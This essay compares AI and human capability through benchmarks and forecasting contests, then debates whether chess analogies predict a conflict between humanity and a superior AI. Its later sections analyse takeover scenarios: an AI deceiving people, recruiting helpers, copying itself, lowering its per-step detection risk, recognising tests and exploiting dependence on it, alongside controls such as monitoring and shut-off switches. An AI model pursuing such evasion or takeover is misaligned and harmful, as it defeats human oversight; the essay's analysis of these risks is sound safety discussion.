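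Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The paper that introduced it (Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best AI score in early 2025 was 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. If we treat each question as a game against the exam, that is a gain of about 600 Elo points, though some of it may come from the tools the newer model was allowed to use. No individual could answer questions in so many specialties, so a comparison with "the best human" would need a different expert for each subject.

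People still do better at tasks that depend on judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers when a computer can check them, but this is much harder when experts disagree about what a good answer is.

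OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. By October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Yet METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, gave it a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 11.3 hours. The success rate also varied widely with the type of task.

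| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing software to run models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that their seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher believed their own judgment of which ideas were worth pursuing was still better than the models', but wasn't at all sure this would last.

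Cost can also change the comparison. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very efficient. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per run, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so above $3,300 human work was better value than any of the six models. Newer models have been released since.

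### What one number hides

OpenAI has also proposed comparing models by their perplexity before the later stages of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, barely differ in perplexity. Over the same period, METR's time horizons rose from four minutes to about six hours. Perplexity reflected almost none of that progress because the progress came from later training.

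An average like Epoch's index covers more skills, but two systems with the same average can be useful for very different things. Suppose a project has three stages, and an agent's chances of completing them are 79%, 29% and 25%, as in three of the rows above, for an average of 44%. If it has to complete all three without help and the stages are independent, it succeeds less than 6% of the time. An agent with a 44% chance at every stage would succeed 8.5% of the time, and one with chances of 100%, 100% and 0% would never succeed, even though its average is 67%.

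If a person takes over the two weak stages and always completes them, the uneven agent's project succeeds 79% of the time and the evenly skilled agent's succeeds 44% of the time. The uneven agent does worse than the other alone but much better with help, and a ranking by a single number can't show both.

Uneven abilities matter even more for superintelligence, which is defined as excelling at "virtually all" tasks. A system could be thousands of Elo points above the best human at mathematics and hacking and still not qualify because it was mediocre at judging research ideas. Improving at what it already did best would raise its average score without bringing it closer to meeting the definition.

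## Whether skill gaps in games carry over to real conflicts

Chess comes up often in arguments about a possible conflict between humanity and a much more capable AI. People disagree about how closely such a conflict would resemble a one-sided chess game. Most of these arguments concern systems that don't exist yet, such as superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people.

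### The argument from chess

Yudkowsky summarized the argument in a six-minute talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He can predict that a listener would lose to Stockfish, but not how. Similarly, he expects a smarter AI to defeat humanity but can't say how. He expects it to find strategies and technologies that kill people quickly and reliably, rather than send marching robot armies that people could fight. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument about any AI that acts in the real world.

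According to titotal, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, similarly compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought it pointless to discuss the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

Failing to imagine an attack is weak evidence of safety. A novice who sees no threat on the board has learned little about what a grandmaster is planning. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Tessa makes a similar point about weaknesses when she says that other International Masters might be able to find and exploit flaws in Assi's play, but that doesn't mean Humman could.

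The forecast that Stockfish will win relies on an equal start, fixed rules and a long record of earlier games, as well as on Stockfish's greater skill. Critics of the analogy between chess and real conflict mostly argue that people would start a real conflict far ahead, or that extra skill would matter less than it does in chess.

### The extra queen

titotal's answer to Miles is that an amateur can beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, he argues, they might have a comparable advantage. They could use all the world's armed forces against it while it still depended on them for electricity and servers. He adds that Miles's reasoning would also predict that Stockfish reliably beats him at queen odds, when in fact it won one game in ten. He even suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a more intelligent hostile one.

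The best reply is that Stockfish was not built to play at odds. LeelaQueenOdds, a bot trained to play without its queen, is roughly even with International Masters at blitz. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1100 would score about one point in 1,800 games against it. That figure is a long extrapolation, and slower games would help the human, but a player at that level would clearly not win 90%. Someone who had seen only titotal's games would have badly overestimated how safe a queen's head start is.

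titotal also adapted to the handicap by trading pieces whenever he could, while Stockfish played much as it would in a normal game. In that respect he was the more flexible of the two. An AGI would presumably adapt as well, so people would need a larger head start against it than his games suggest.

Some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome, so titotal's basic point still holds. Leela can't win with only a king, for example. Nobody knows how large an advantage people would need in a real conflict, and titotal concedes that his experiment provides very little evidence about this. The queen gave him 30% more material than Stockfish, but he thinks humanity would need far more than 30% more people, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered.

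Chess players can find the break-even handicap by removing a piece and playing again, but nobody can rerun a war this way, and there is no agreed way to add up soldiers, power stations and computers. People also disagree about whether humans or an AI would start with more resources. One of titotal's readers counts knowledge as a resource and argues that an AI trained on most of the world's information would have a huge advantage. Another points out that computer opponents in strategy video games often get extra resources at higher difficulty levels, and skilled humans reliably beat them anyway.

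### People with tools

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, object that chess leaves out the tools people would have in a real conflict, including AI systems of their own. The relevant comparison is therefore between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a company run entirely by AI.

Barak and Edelman distinguish between AI systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, and systems that plan over many years. They assume that both kinds will exist and that AI will far surpass today's humans in many fields. But to take control, a system with long-term goals would have to be more powerful than future people assisted by excellent short-term systems. Barak and Edelman doubt that it would be, for two main reasons.

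One reason skill gaps may matter less in real conflicts than in games is that the distant future is harder to predict. Advanced weather models are much better than simple ones over a few days, but the difference shrinks as the forecast gets longer. If companies and countries are similarly chaotic, a brilliant ten-year plan may work no better than a sensible one.

The other reason is that long-term planning is hard to train. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a long series of steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, it rarely gets a reward to learn from. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, about 37% of 100-step attempts will reach the end, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts will.

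Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman infer that quick information processing, which they see as AI's main advantage, matters less for long-term decisions. But in the same data, executives' average scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest companies to 0.85 at the largest. The scores also cover only the human range, so they can't show what an agent far above it could do.

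The argument from chaos is weaker against an agent that can react. A strategist that notices changes and corrects course faster than its rivals may not need a ten-year forecast. The training problem hasn't stopped progress so far, since METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI systems can complete have risen from seconds to many hours, though that is still far short of years. A reader of the essay adds that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that gave it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists.

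In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say it is a mistake to compare the intelligence of people and AI. They think the comparison should be about power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have gained through technology rather than better brains. They consider AI another such technology, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

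They consider chess unusual because it rewards rapid calculation, which is why a human working with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. In the slides *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). He argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

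Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, for example by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing switches that shut it off automatically. They expect companies to do this mostly out of self-interest, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. But their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and in a war each side might have strong reasons to give its systems more power than is safe.

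People with AI tools also may not match an AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI was better at a task than the humans it worked with, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. People could accept all of their AI's advice, but then their safety would depend on whether that AI was trustworthy.

### How the real world differs from chess

Both chess players can see the whole board, but in a real conflict each side can hide its plans, which usually helps the side that is better at deception. titotal himself lists secret information and betrayal among the things that favour the more intelligent side. But people have one large advantage over an AI system, which is that they can put copies of it in invented situations and watch what it does, as researchers did when they replayed the Mythos 5 incident. The system can't run copies of them. This advantage shrinks as AI systems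 get better at recognising tests.

Deception might also let an AI recruit human helpers. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount some of the experiments that suggest otherwise because the subjects gave up little by agreeing, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and compare the task to persuading a dog to give up a bone. But an AI that could contact a million people wouldn't need to persuade any particular one. If one person in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have 100 helpers, though any of the other 999,900 might report it.

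Real conflicts allow new kinds of action, including inventing new technology. This generally favours the more capable side, because it can search more of the possibilities. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, shows how this can happen even in a game. In a contest to design war fleets, it sent large numbers of immobile, defenceless ships into battle and sank its own ships as soon as they were damaged. Other entrants had assumed that a fleet should behave like a real navy. But the organisers objected, and Lenat backed down. An AI with a brilliant strategy may likewise fail if people can change the rules in time.

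Chess players can't gather extra pieces before a game, but an AI might be able to earn money, acquire computers and copy itself before anyone knew there was a conflict. Delay helps whichever side grows faster, and people could also use the time to improve their defences and build better AI systems of their own. But if the AI can choose when the conflict begins, comparing the two sides' resources today may be misleading.

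titotal's advantage therefore depends on early detection. A reader objects that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a hostile AI wouldn't announce itself when it was weakest. The objection is strong, but an AI that is good at hiding may still have to do it many times. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and people have a 5% chance of noticing each one. The chance that they notice nothing is only 36%. If the AI is skilful enough to reduce the risk to 1% per step, that chance rises to 82%.

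Today's AI systems also depend on people for electricity, repairs and new hardware, which gives people an advantage for as long as it lasts. titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm at 800 km/h. One reader replied that the AI might be the one to launch the missile, leaving the humans no time to think. People could also come to depend on AI. If hospitals and power grids relied on an AI system, switching it off would disrupt them, and people might hesitate to do it.

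Chance usually helps the weaker side in a single contest, but over many contests it helps whichever side can survive more failures. An attack with a 10% chance of success will probably fail, but ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Chance therefore helps people if they would shut the AI down after one failure, but it helps the AI if copies of it could keep trying. Yudkowsky stresses that people couldn't learn from a final defeat, because nobody would be left to try again.

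### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many real problems have a high irreducible error, meaning error that no amount of skill can remove because the outcome is partly random. They think humans are already close to that limit in some areas. They therefore made the testable prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

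The forecasting website Metaculus runs competitions that are relevant to this question. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in its seasonal Metaculus Cup, ahead of hundreds of other entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won the Cup before. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in the previous Cup. It also warns that the Cup has only about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part. With so many entrants, the winner probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

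Each season, Metaculus also compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best AI systems, which it calls bots. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's scores for six seasons. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Did the professionals clearly win? |
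|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a difference at least that large about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

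A statistical tie doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring comparison, which used 99 questions, the margin of error meant the bots could have been anywhere from 4.87 points worse than the professionals to 2.37 points better. Metaculus cautions against treating that result as a real tie.

The tie is also almost no evidence for or against a ceiling on forecasting skill near the human level. AI forecasters would tie with human experts if both were near such a ceiling, but also if AI were passing through the human level on its way to becoming far better. Telling these apart will take several more seasons of results. If scores stay near zero while AI systems keep improving at other things, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. The change from spring to summer was too small to show a trend in either direction.

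*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. The team results don't yet show that the forecasting prediction is false. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people, and so far it has only matched them. They also left open how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poorly calibrated probabilities, so a narrow AI lead might not prove the prediction wrong.

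The comparison may not be purely between people and machines, either. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that top human forecasters already use AI for research. If the professionals did so here, their score partly reflects the AI's help. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is about people who use tools.

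### How much room there is above human forecasters

Other evidence on how much forecasting can improve is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves. The study found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models at forecasting sports results and films' earnings. Reeves takes this as a sign that little further improvement is possible.

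Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, disagrees. The percentages measure the change in typical error, which falls only slightly even when forecasts get much better. In the sports data, switching from the statistical model to the market improved accuracy half as much as giving the model information about how good the teams were. Sports are also designed to be hard to predict, because hardly anyone would watch if the result were obvious.

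A small percentage reduction in error can hide a large difference between forecasters. Suppose a team has a true 70% chance of winning each of many games. The typical error (the root mean square, which the study used) is 0.458 for someone who always says 70% and 0.469 for someone who always says 60%. Correcting a ten-point mistake in every forecast therefore reduces the error by only about 2%, though it would be worth a lot of money to a gambler. How much error is irreducible also depends on what the forecaster knows. If a better-informed forecaster could tell in advance which of these games the team would win, then the true chance was not 70% in every game.

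Skill does make a large difference among people. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is some evidence that the value of skill doesn't decline rapidly at longer range, although 300 days is short compared with the plans Barak and Edelman have in mind.

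Betting records are less informative than they look. One developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This suggests that market prices contained exploitable errors, but it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and results that make the news are rarely typical. *The copier line* covers all 527 forecasters, human and AI, on ForecastBench, a test that showed them the market price for some questions. It finds that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably did better.

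In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores all come from a single exercise in 2024, so AI systems that have kept improving are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Metaculus's comparison avoids this problem because its professionals answer new questions each season.

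Most of these tests measure how well a forecaster predicts whether something will happen. In a conflict, each side also needs to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026, about a year after that test, expected gradual improvement but still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters at such questions. So even a clear AI lead on Metaculus's ordinary questions wouldn't show that AI was better at strategy.

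### Unequal wars and the conquistadors

History has many conflicts between unequal sides, but they are poor experiments. *How David Beats Goliath*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes a New Yorker article about the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. He studied wars of the past two hundred years in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other, measured by armed strength and population. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, which corresponds to an Elo gap of only about 160 points. In Jones's experiments with Hex, a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth about 500 points.

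Weak sides that fought unconventionally, for example by avoiding open battle, reportedly won 63.6% of the time, but the article's figures are not quite consistent. Arreguín-Toft reports that weak sides fought conventionally in 152 of 202 conflicts and lost 119 of those, which leaves 33 wins. If weak sides won 28.5% of all 202 conflicts, or about 58, they won about 25 of the other 50, which is half rather than 63.6%. He may have used different sets of cases for different figures.

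Readers in the discussion raise more serious problems. A weak side may fight only when it sees a way to win, and may choose an unconventional strategy only when it has found a promising one. Historians may also be more likely to call an uprising a war if it succeeded. And in many of these conflicts, a large country had invaded a small one and could withdraw when the war became too expensive, which a side fighting for its survival can't do.

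Even with these flaws, the study is a reason not to assume that superior resources guarantee victory. It is much weaker evidence about skill, because it didn't measure which side was more capable. Either side in the dispute over AI could cite the results. A clever AI might overcome humanity's larger resources, or people might find an unconventional way to beat a stronger AI, much as an otherwise weak program beat KataGo.

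Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) argues from three conquests that moderate advantages in technology and experience can let a very small group take over a region within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the main Indian Ocean ports for Portugal with a few thousand men.

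Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people in Mexico and Peru, which had nothing to do with the invaders' skill. Kokotajlo includes Afonso partly because the Portuguese in Asia did not benefit from disease in this way. But Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso are all famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. To estimate how often such small forces win, we would need a list of all the expeditions, including the forgotten ones.

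The conquests also show that counting each side's resources can be misleading. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were local people, many of them from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. Someone who counted only the 500 Spaniards on Cortés's side would have missed nearly all of his eventual army. Likewise, forecasters who count all the world's armies and power stations on humanity's side assume that nobody who controls them would side with the AI.
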